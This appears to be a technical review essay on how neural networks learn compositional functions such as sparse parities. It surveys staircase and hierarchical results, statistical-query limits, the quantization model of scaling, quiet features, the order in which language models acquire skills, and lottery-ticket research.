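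In all these results, how hard a program is to learn depends on the data as well as on the program. The same chain of lookups, in the same architecture, can be practically impossible to learn from one dataset and easy to learn from another. If we know only that a network learned something complicated, we can infer that training had some feasible route to it, but not which intermediate tasks provided that route.

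### Depth and reuse

In a staircase with one new bit per step, a product of *k* bits takes *k* steps. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study a faster-growing version, the hierarchical staircase, in which each new product can combine several products that the network has already learned. With eight inputs, one such function contains these terms, weighted so that each level counts equally:

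- *x*₁*x*₂, *x*₃*x*₄, *x*₅*x*₆ and *x*₇*x*₈
- *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ and *x*₅*x*₆*x*₇*x*₈
- the product of all eight

A deep network can learn the pairs in its first layer, multiply them into fours in its second, and so on. The depth it needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Ren and colleagues proved that training can efficiently find weights that do this. They also proved that networks of any fixed depth can't approximate such functions once the number of inputs is large enough, if the activation functions are smooth and the weights aren't too large.

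Of the results so far, this comes closest to supporting step 3, since the deep network succeeds by reusing each product in the next layer. But much of that success depends on the training procedure. It trains one layer at a time, lists every small combination of the available features, fits their coefficients one by one, and discards the combinations whose coefficients are near zero. If two combinations compute the same product, the first one fitted accounts for the product's whole effect and the second stays at zero, which leaves a single copy to reuse. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts both at once, so both would have a nonzero gradient and grow. Ren and colleagues say the next problem is to train more standard networks end to end.

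### Representable does not mean learnable

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a case similar to Furman's for composition from simple pieces, which they call compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from a moderate number of pieces that each depend on only a few variables. They prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, essentially because a computation can be unrolled into a circuit of gates with a few inputs each. Deep networks can therefore represent all such functions without an exponential number of weights.

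This result is too general to help the argument from search cost much. Parity is compositionally sparse because a chain of two-bit parities computes it, and encryption is compositionally sparse too. The property implies that a compact network exists, but Danhofer and colleagues stress that it is not sufficient for learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples of their inputs and outputs. Learning becomes feasible if there is a training set for each part, which is the kind of help that Kim and Suzuki's scored steps provide.

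### How far the impossibility results reach

Some gradient methods can still learn the parity of many bits. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, parity included. Their construction uses one example per update, so the slopes reflect that example instead of an average. It also starts from a network whose weights are arranged so that the updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. These starting weights are the same whichever bits the parity depends on.

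But Abbe and Sandon proved that, with large batches and some noise, gradient descent can learn *k*-bit parity efficiently only if *k* stays fixed as *n* grows, whatever the starting network. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that which result applies depends on how the batch size compares with the precision of the slopes. If slopes are rounded to multiples of 1/1,024, the general construction still works with batches of fewer than 128 examples, and the statistical-query limit takes full effect only with batches well above a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that a statistical-query bound applies to a particular training method only if someone can show that approximate averages are enough to reproduce its updates.

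Nobody trains networks from starting weights like these. For ordinary random starting weights, Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training fails on such targets even without added noise. Their construction is still instructive because it reverses the order of events in the argument from search cost. Different parts of the network have different functions before training begins, and those parts let training reach the solution without a series of improvements in the loss.

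The calculations also assume that every input string is equally likely. If each bit is instead 1 only a quarter of the time and there are three secret bits, each secret bit matches the parity label on 62.5 per cent of strings, and every other bit on about 53 per cent. A learner can then find the secret bits one at a time. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently from suitable input distributions, and real data are rarely as uniform as random bits. We therefore can't infer from the theorems how often practical training involves a task with no partial credit.

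### A learner that doesn't need steps

Gradient descent moves from one setting of a network's weights to the next, while an idealised Bayesian learner evaluates every setting at once. It starts with a probability for each setting, called the prior, and raises the probability of those that fit the data. No computer could do this for a large network, but theorists can still work out what the result would be.

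*A circuit prior in NN-bayes* presents a theorem about this ideal. For certain priors, and with other caveats, a Bayesian neural network favours functions that a small circuit can compute, even if the network has far more weights than it needs, so it can learn them from little data. A circuit of about 2,000 gates can compute the parity of 1,000 bits. In discussing the result, its presenters say that the Bayesian learner would learn this function but gradient descent would not. They add that training works in practice if the target also includes the parities of smaller groups of bits, arranged in a tree.

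So the need for steps comes from the search, not from a preference for simple solutions. A prior that favours small circuits doesn't penalise a small circuit for being monolithic. This case also shows how a preference for brevity differs from the low-hanging fruit prior, because a short program fits perfectly but training can't reach it.

### Steps in training and parts in the network

The theorems on parity and leaps limit how much a network can learn between one improvement in the loss and the next. They don't require the network to keep each improvement as a distinct part, and the two-layer networks for which Abbe and colleagues proved their result about leaps couldn't easily do so. Every hidden neuron in those networks reads the raw inputs, so a neuron that has helped to compute *x*₁*x*₂ can't pass the result to another neuron that helps to compute *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. All that survives from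 the earlier stage is larger weights on the inputs that matter.

Deeper networks can pass results from one layer to the next, and in proofs about these networks, the steps end up in successive layers. But the training set-ups in the proofs encourage this. In *The staircase property*, training adjusts one neuron at a time and holds the others fixed. Ren and colleagues finish training each layer before starting the next. Wang and colleagues give every layer its own output and fix the weights that determine where the layer writes its results. Ordinary training lacks these safeguards against the kind of drift in the price-tag example.

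Whether the easy examples stay in the training data also matters. If they are mixed with hard ones throughout, the network must keep answering them correctly. If they come first and then stop, later training rewards short chains only as parts of long ones, so the network could change how it computes the short chains as long as it still gets the long ones right.

Even if a network computed each step of a staircase in its own layer, the steps would be separable in only one direction. An engineer could delete the layer that computes the longest product without affecting the shorter ones, but deleting the first layer would break all the later steps because they depend on it.

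## Skills acquired one after another during training

On parity and at least one other task, networks make no visible progress for a long time and then learn quickly. Their performance plotted against training time forms an S-curve, which is flat, then steep, then flat again. Such a curve can appear when several components have to be right together and all of them are improving steadily.

### Why progress starts slowly and then speeds up

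Take a grid of numbers in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is *a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ, like a multiplication table with unusual numbers along its edges. The learner doesn't know the lists *a* and *b*. It has two adjustable lists of its own, *x* and *y*, fills its grid with *x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ, and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the two grids. If *a* and *b* each have length 1, every update adds the following to the learner's lists:

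- to *x*: *η* · [(*b*·*y*) *a* − |*y*|² *x*]
- to *y*: *η* · [(*a*·*x*) *b* − |*x*|² *y*]

The number *b*·*y* measures how much of *b* the list *y* already contains. The part of the update to *x* that moves it towards *a* is proportional to this number, so *x* approaches *a* quickly only if *y* already contains much of *b*, and vice versa. Two random lists contain very little of *a* and *b*, so at first the updates mainly shrink the random content, which lowers the loss a little and then leaves it almost flat. Meanwhile, the small amount of correct content in each list speeds up the growth of correct content in the other.

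Once the random content is gone, and if both lists are equally good, the learned share of the target, *r* = (*a*·*x*)(*b*·*y*), follows a logistic curve:

d*r*/d*t* = 2*r*(1 − *r*)

If *r* starts at 0.0001, it takes the same time to rise to 0.01, then to 0.5, and then to 0.99. The loss, which is proportional to (1 − *r*)², falls by 2 per cent in the first period, to a quarter of its starting value by the end of the second, and almost to zero by the end of the third. If the learner knew *b* from the start, *x* would move straight towards *a* and there would be no plateau.

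The two lists are a monolithic solution, since neither is useful without the other, but training finds them quickly. Starting with *r* a hundred times smaller adds only one more period of the same length. Training time rises steeply when more components have to be right together. Suppose the learner adjusts several numbers whose product should be 1, and all of them start at 0.01. Getting halfway takes about 5 units of time with two numbers, 100 with three and 5,000 with four. If they start at 0.5, all three cases take less than 2 units. The exponential growth from the counting argument remains, but how much it matters depends on the starting weights. Attention heads are a practical example of such a product, because a head works only if four weight matrices fit together.

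Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, applied the two-component case to skills. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, and it grows at a rate proportional to the share of training examples that involve the skill. A skill that appears half as often follows the same S-curve at half the speed. They fitted one constant to a network learning a single three-bit parity, then used it to predict when a two-layer network would learn each of five parities with different frequencies, and the model captured the timing of all five. The model has the parity functions built in, so it describes how fast a skill grows but not how a network finds the right bits.

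### The quantization model

As language models grow or train for longer, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. Particular abilities, on the other hand, can appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both observations with three assumptions:

- Prediction depends on many distinct skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't.
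- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies at which quanta are useful follow a power law.

They describe a quantum as an "indivisible computational module". If we number the quanta from most to least used, the probability that a random example needs quantum *k* is

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(*α* + 1)) / *ζ*(*α* + 1)

where *α* sets how quickly the frequencies fall and the constant *ζ*(*α* + 1) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each example needs one quantum, and that learning it cuts the loss on that example from *B* to *A*. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

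*L*ₙ = *A* + (*B* − *A*) · (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ *A* + constant · *n*^(−*α*)

The sum in brackets is the share of examples whose quantum the network has not yet learned. With *α* = 1, that share is about 5.8 per cent after 10 quanta, 0.6 per cent after 100 and 0.06 per cent after 1,000. Each new quantum causes a small, sudden drop in the loss, but there are so many of these drops that the total loss appears to fall smoothly.

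Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of weights, so a network ten times larger learns ten times as many quanta. They also assume that learning quantum *k* takes a number of training steps proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. After *S* steps, the loss above the minimum is then proportional to *S*^(−*α*/(*α* + 1)).

One experiment tested this idea on 500 sparse parity tasks. In each task, a network had to work out whether the sum of 3 particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even, without being told which 3 mattered. Extra input bits showed which task to solve, and the task frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly. Networks solved more tasks when they were larger or had more training data, roughly in order from the most frequent task to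 the least.

Language models fit less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. The average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083, so a model with ten times as many parameters had about 17 per cent less loss. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta each help a little with these tokens, but gradual learning would produce the same pattern, so most tokens provide little evidence for or against the first assumption. Researchers still use the quanta model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why more expressive language models reach a lower loss on the same budget, and assumes that each task is "either unlearned or learned".

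### Demand and conditional complexity

The original model orders skills by how useful they are and ignores the possibility that one skill makes another easier to learn. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) add this possibility in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. For example, *x*⁸ might be very hard for a network to learn directly, but much easier to compute by learning squaring and applying it three times.

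They call the share of examples that need a skill *q* its demand, *p*. Each gradient update averages over all examples. If the examples that don't need *q* contribute nothing systematic towards it, the network moves towards *q* at a speed proportional to *p* · *s*, where *s* is the average slope on the examples that do need it. If it has to move a distance *d* through the space of weights, the time it takes is

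*T* ∝ *d* / (*p* · *s*) = *κ* / *p*

Here *κ* = *d*/*s* is the skill's conditional complexity, so called because both the distance and the slope depend on what the network has already learned. A skill with complexity 6 that is needed in 10 per cent of examples takes as long to learn as one with complexity 3 that is needed in 5 per cent. If an earlier skill lowers the complexity from 6 to 2, the learning time falls by two thirds.

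To test the effect of demand alone, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 two-bit parities of equal difficulty, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The loss on each task fell sharply, but at different times for different tasks. The average loss fell much more smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop for a typical task. Frequency explained much of the order in which the network learned the tasks, but not all of it. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean learning exactly in order of frequency. It ranged from −0.63 to −0.77 in four repeat runs with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies.

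A second experiment used tasks with two parts that the network learned at different times. Each of 32 tasks combined one private input bit with a three-bit parity that eight tasks shared. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and otherwise 1. The private bit alone determines the answer when it is 0. When it is 1, answers of 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the average uncertainty given only the private bit is half a bit. In the task that Minniti and colleagues examined most closely, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity.

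The network learned in steps, but that doesn't show that it reused the parts. The loss curve would look the same whether the eight tasks shared one parity circuit or each had its own copy, and Minniti and colleagues say that the run doesn't establish how the network computes its answers.

### Building on a part or taking a shortcut

The most informative experiment for the argument from search cost has tasks on two levels. The answer to a parent task is the parity of two secret bits. The answer to a child task is 0 if the parent's answer and the parity of two further bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The network gets the input bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, but no indication of which tasks are related. It can learn the parent first and build the child on it, or learn the child directly from the input bits.

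Minniti and colleagues kept the functions the same and changed only how often training questions were about children compared with parents. They counted how many of the 96 children across three runs the network learned before their parents.

| Questions about a child for each question about its parent | Children learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

At a ratio of 5, the network mastered most children before their parents, so it can't have built those children on parents it had already mastered. Whether the network could build on a part or took a shortcut depended on the frequencies in the data, not on the structure of the problem. The formula *T* ∝ *κ*/*p* roughly explains why. Since the order switches for most children between ratios of 2 and 5, learning a typical child directly must be about two to five times as hard as learning its parent. The shortcut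 is faster once the ratio of the child's frequency in the data to its parent's exceeds that difference in difficulty.

The evidence for reuse at a ratio of 1.1 is weaker than the evidence for shortcuts at 5. The network learned the parent tasks first, so it could have built on them, but if two tasks were equally common, it would learn the simpler one first even without reuse. In a separate hierarchy of 60 tasks with more levels, frequency explained about 91 per cent of the variation in learning time, and each extra level made a task only 1.14 times slower to learn. Minniti and colleagues conclude that depth slows learning mildly in this hierarchy, and that the result does not show that the network strictly needs to learn parents first or that it reuses their circuits.

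These results weaken step 3 of the argument, which infers from successful training that the network has small, reused parts. Even when a problem has an obvious reusable part, there can be a faster way for the network to solve it without that part. To predict which solution a network will use, we would need to know how often its training data require the part on its own.

### The domino effect

The relation between frequency and learning time also depends on the training method. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times or so, and rapid progress on it began just after the network had finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect.

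Their explanation is that the two tasks compete for the same weights. The network was trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. An extreme version moves every weight by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the network is still learning the common task, that task has much steeper slopes and determines which way nearly every weight moves. Once the network has learned it, those slopes vanish and the rare task determines the direction instead. Because the steps don't shrink with the slopes, the rare task then takes about as long to learn as the common one did. In a simplified mathematical model, plain gradient descent gave learning times close to 1/*p*, the extreme method gave a fixed delay, and Adam was in between.

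This kind of sequence arises because the skills are not separate. Liu, Liu and colleagues also trained networks to square two numbers, the second of which was zero 99 per cent of the time. Over 100 random starts, ordinary networks clearly learned the two tasks in sequence. Networks split into two independent halves did not, and they finished sooner. Learning one skill after another is therefore poor evidence that a network keeps them in separate parts.

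A different experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* shows earlier skills making a later one easier to learn. A network learned the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to master the four-bit parity right after the two-bit parities. When the four-bit task was replaced with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which the two-bit parities don't help with, the network learned it much later. But the network had two layers, so the help most likely came from larger weights on the right bits, not from reuse of the two-bit parities it had already computed.

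### Quiet features

In the quantization model, a skill counts as learned when the loss falls, but parts of the skill can be present earlier. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten standard algorithms, such as binary addition and graph search. On six of them, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of amounts of compute and then fell quickly.

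Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For several tasks, the probes could read intermediate results of the standard algorithm before the loss fell. When the task was addition, for example, they could read the carry, the digit that passes from one column to the next. Naidu and colleagues call these intermediate results quiet features.

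A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Removing a feature from the activations tests whether the network uses it. In a network that had mastered 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the queue of places still to visit raised the loss on graph search from 0.001 to 0.13. But removing the next digit of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition, though it seriously harmed performance on 32-bit addition.

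Quiet features are a problem for the strict version of step 2, which requires every piece to lower the loss noticeably as the network learns it. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the tasks are nearly all-or-nothing, so a few correct subroutines reduce the loss only slightly until the network has learned the rest. A slight reduction may still be enough to guide training, as small differences in slope were with parity. The features also did not always appear in the order the algorithm uses them, since some that depend on each other seemed to emerge at the same time.

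At the largest compute budgets, many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss had fallen. Naidu and colleagues think the networks may have switched to other representations, but did not investigate this. If so, a finished network does not always contain the features that helped it reach a solution during training.

### The order of skills in language models

The tasks described so far are artificial, and researchers designed their parts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for similar patterns in language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies that the developers had saved during training. They tested 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned when the model's accuracy on it first passed a fixed threshold.

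The models acquired skills in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, even though some of the models had very different training data. Copying emerged early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and harder tasks. In 54 of 76 comparisons between a composite task and its parts, the composite emerged no earlier than either part. It emerged before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in 3.

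We would expect this whether or not models build complex skills from simpler ones. Suppose a model has a separate circuit for each composite task, and that circuit carries out two steps that fail independently. To get 80 per cent of the composite answers right, it needs about 89 per cent accuracy on each step. The composite will therefore tend to pass the threshold later, even without a shared circuit. The agreement between models also depends on how the threshold is chosen. It dropped substantially when Liu, Sun and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a certain fraction of each model's own best score.

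They also compared the models' internal representations of the tasks. They could predict the learning curve of a composite task they had left out from the curves of tasks with similar representations. Predictions based only on simple tasks were less accurate for every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks seem to have something in common that their parts lack, which is hard to explain if a composite skill is nothing more than its parts.

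### Is progress really discrete?

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known version of this criticism, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. For example, a ten-word answer might count as correct only if every word is right. If errors are independent and the accuracy on each word rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted such results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps could be real.

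This criticism applies to the exact-match scores in the language-model study, but less to the parity experiments, where the loss itself fell sharply. Averages can also hide jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed together during training. In both arithmetic and English text, they found frequent sudden improvements that were not visible in the overall loss. Even a real jump need not come from a discrete change inside the network. In the example with two lists, the weights change gradually throughout, and *r* grows by a steady percentage during the plateau, so "learned or not learned" is reasonable only as a coarse summary of that curve.

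We also can't tell from a smooth power law whether a network learns discrete skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* describes two existing explanations for the power law and tries to unify them. One is the quantization model, in which the network learns discrete skills. In the other, the network has no discrete skills and approximates a smooth function more closely as it gets more resources.

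The greatest weakness of the quantization model is that nobody has an independent way to identify the quanta. In the parity experiments, the researchers chose them. In language models, Michaud and colleagues recovered them afterwards by grouping predictions with similar gradients, but Liu, Sun and colleagues object that these groups often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

Minniti and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt with a small transformer that turns digits into English number names. They recorded how much each training update helped each prediction, and looked for skills that are either on or off for a given prediction. From 13 candidate skills, they built a simpler model with about a third as many parameters, which chose the same next word as the transformer 85 per cent of the time. But the on-or-off skills accounted for only 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in the update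 data, depending on the layer, while the same number of factors without that restriction accounted for 75 to 79 per cent. Much of what the network learned evidently doesn't divide into on-or-off skills.

They also wrote a short program for naming numbers, turned it into a model with 20 parts, and trained an ordinary transformer to match that model's internal results as well as the correct answers. The transformer's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent overall, and from 61.7 to 89 per cent on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. It could evidently represent a better solution than the one it learned from 300 examples alone.

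Minniti and colleagues define a quantum by its effect on the network's behaviour and allow several quanta to share the same weights, so even a complete list of quanta would not be a list of separable parts.

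## Lottery tickets and searching in parallel

In the two-list example, training took less time when the lists already contained more of the right content at the start. Starting weights are random, so a good start is partly luck. A larger network has more chances of one because it contains many groups of neurons with different starting weights, and gradient descent adjusts all of them at every update. If one group starts close to a solution, training may only have to develop that group. A large network would then be searching through many candidate circuits in parallel.

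This idea became well known through *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). A dense network has most of the possible connections between neighbouring layers, while a sparse one has few. The hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy, in no more training steps, when trained alone from those same starting weights. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

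### Iterative magnitude pruning

They found tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set a fixed share of the weights, those closest to zero, permanently to zero. The record of which weights remain is the mask.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

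Step 4 was the new part. Researchers had pruned trained networks for decades and could often remove 90 per cent of the weights without losing accuracy, but the pruned networks usually did worse when trained from scratch.

The main test used LeNet, a small network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each round removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights, or 10 per cent in the output layer. After about 15 rounds, roughly 9,600 weights (3.6 per cent) were left. When trained from its original starting values, this subnetwork was as accurate as the full network and learned as fast. Larger tickets did better than the full network. One with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner.

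As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. These networks became less accurate than the full network once only 21 per cent of the weights remained, whereas the tickets did so at about 3 per cent. The pattern of connections therefore can't explain the result by itself. The tickets' weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so they weren't already close to their final values at the start.

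Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that SGD finds and trains a subnetwork with good starting weights. Larger networks would then be easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. The number of possible tickets that keep 3.6 per cent of LeNet's weights has about 18,000 digits. But each weight belongs to many of these subnetworks, and training computes only one slope for it at each update, so the subnetworks are not separate trials.

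The procedure trains the full network first and then retrains after every round of pruning, so it doesn't reduce the computation the search takes. It shows only afterwards that a smaller network could have learned the task.

### Larger networks need a later starting point

The original result didn't carry over to larger networks under standard training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested VGG-16, a network with 14.7 million weights, on small photographs in ten categories. The full network was 93.7 per cent accurate. A network with only 1.5 per cent of the weights, trained from their original starting values, was 90.9 per cent accurate. Training the same small network from new random values gave 91.0 per cent, so the original starting values didn't help.

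Resetting the weights to their values from early in training, a method called rewinding, solved the problem. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 subnetworks matched the full network when rewound to about step 1,000, or 1.6 per cent of the way through training. Subnetworks of ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the thousand-category photograph collection ImageNet, had to be rewound to about 5.5 per cent of the way through.

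To find out what changes in this early period, they trained two copies of a subnetwork on the same data in different random orders, then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If every blend works about as well as the two copies, both copies have reached the same low-loss region. The most heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when their copies met this condition. For LeNet, data order made little difference even from the start, but in the larger networks it could still lead to a different solution until some way into training.

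This makes the lottery interpretation less convincing for large networks. At the earliest point where rewinding works, the weights are no longer a random draw, and Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets". *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) describes one proposed explanation, that the ticket already lies in the same loss basin as the trained dense network. The mask comes from that trained network, so it contains information about a solution the full network already found. The ticket's success therefore doesn't show that it was a separate candidate during the original training.

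Another explanation for the benefits of size doesn't involve lucky subnetworks. The *'NN sparsity' directory*, an annotated online bibliography, describes the common view that large networks have smoother loss landscapes. A small network can get stuck where a larger one still has a direction in which to improve. Both explanations predict that large networks are easier to train and that researchers can prune them afterwards.

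### Subnetworks that need no training

According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any change to its weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found such subnetworks by giving every weight a score and keeping the 30 per cent with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent adjusted the scores but not the weights.

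They applied this method to Wide ResNet-50, which has 69 million weights. The resulting subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and classified 73.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. A fully trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, did equally well, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1 per cent. The random weights that worked best all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. Random weights drawn from a bell curve gave an accuracy of 68 per cent.

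The subnetwork's weights needed no training, but finding it required a search by gradient descent. Specifying which 30 per cent of 69 million weights to keep takes about 60 million bits, and that choice contains everything the network learned about photographs.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof of the strong form in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For any target network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. The proof approximates the target one weight at a time, using random weights that happen to be close to the target weight.

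This takes a very wide network. If the target weight is 0.3, the required accuracy is 0.001, and the random weights lie between −1 and 1, each random weight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being close enough. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) uses sums of several random weights instead. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, and typically hundreds of them add up to within 0.001 of the target.

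For a target network with *d* neurons per layer and *l* layers, this idea reduced the required width from about *d*⁵*l*² to about *d* log(*dl*). With 100 neurons per layer and 10 layers, the width falls from a trillion to a thousand, ignoring constants and the dependence on accuracy. Pensia and colleagues also proved that this is close to the best possible for two-layer networks.

These results extend to the parts of a language model. Attention heads compare words by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) showed that pruning two random matrices together can approximate any such product. They extended the proof to transformers without normalisation layers, which standard transformers use to keep activations in a stable range. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's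 Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, had already found subnetworks in random transformers that reached 98 and 92 per cent of the scores of trained models on two translation tests, although these subnetworks used word representations from a trained model.

The proofs show that good subnetworks exist, but not that anyone can find them efficiently. Malach and colleagues point out that finding the best one is computationally hard in general, because a fast method would also solve hard learning problems. A random network also doesn't contain ready-made neurons that only need selecting. Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is much less powerful than removing individual weights, and can't efficiently reproduce even one ordinary neuron.

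### Width and luck in sparse parity

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied parallel search more directly, using sparse parity. They trained two-layer networks to find *k* secret bits among *n* from a limited set of examples that could be reused during training.

In one part of the theory, each neuron starts connected to *s* randomly chosen inputs, though training can later change its other weights too. A neuron is lucky if its inputs include all the secret bits, which happens with probability roughly (*s*/*n*)^*k*. Training then only has to separate the secret bits from the other inputs the neuron started with. This takes fewer examples, and the number needed grows as *s*^(*k* − 1).

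Suppose 4 of 100 bits are secret. Reducing each neuron's starting connections from 50 to 10 cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 125. It also makes lucky neurons about 1,100 times rarer, so the network has to be much wider to contain one. In a second version, each neuron starts with fewer connections than there are secret bits. If those connections all happen to go to secret bits, the neuron already has part of the answer, and training has to find only the rest.

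Edelman and colleagues tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs. They used 3 or 4 secret bits among 50 to 300, between 10 and 100,000 neurons, and between 100 and a million examples. A run succeeded if the network made at most 10 per cent errors on new examples within 100,000 updates. The main results were:

- **Width and data:** wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets. At some dataset sizes, extra width raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent.
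- **Width and time:** wider networks also needed fewer updates.
- **Data and time:** when there were barely enough examples to learn from, training took many more updates.

Edelman and colleagues say that neither their theory nor their measurements are detailed enough to show exactly how the smallest workable dataset depends on network width. More data didn't always help. At some widths, networks succeeded with a small dataset, failed with a larger one and succeeded again with a still larger one.

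To find the lucky neurons, they also trained a network of 100 neurons on 5 secret bits among 50, with each neuron initially connected to two random inputs. After training, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their starting values and trained the five alone. These neurons learned quickly, while most sets of five with fresh random weights did not. The chance that a given neuron starts connected to two secret bits is about 1 in 120. At least one neuron does in 56 per cent of random networks of 100 neurons, but in only 4 per cent of those with five.

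### The limits of parallel search

Edelman and colleagues also derived a minimum cost for noisy gradient descent, based on the same statistical-query argument as the earlier parity bounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, training fails for some choice of secret bits unless

(parameters × updates × examples) / (probability of success) > ½ · (number of possible sets of secret bits)

More parameters, more updates or a higher accepted failure rate can therefore make up for having few examples. But the formula uses the number of parameters, which is far smaller than the number of subnetworks. A network with a million times as many parameters gets a million times as many slopes per update, however many subnetworks it contains.

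If a program is made of binary choices, running a million times as many trials in parallel is enough for only about 20 more choices. In parity with 1,000 input bits, going from 3 secret bits to 6 multiplies the number of possible sets by about 8 million. A larger network can therefore find somewhat larger monolithic solutions, but the number of trials needed still grows exponentially with the size of the piece being searched for.

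This affects step 2 of the argument from search cost, because a network that starts with a lucky neuron can skip some of the separately useful pieces. A wider network can find a larger piece without partial credit, so greater width slightly weakens the pressure to learn in steps.

### New starting weights and small updates

*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency, scalability and the lack of agreed experimental settings as open problems. More recent work has revised explanations of what makes a ticket work.

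Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, investigated why a mask works poorly with new starting weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the neuron that detects a certain edge might be number 5 in one trained network and number 12 in another. A mask made for the first network then keeps the wrong connections in the second. When they rearranged the mask so that corresponding neurons lined up, it gave higher accuracy than the original mask on several image datasets. This suggests that a ticket works partly because its mask matches the roles that neurons develop from its particular starting weights. Rearranging the mask doesn't remove the computation needed to find it.

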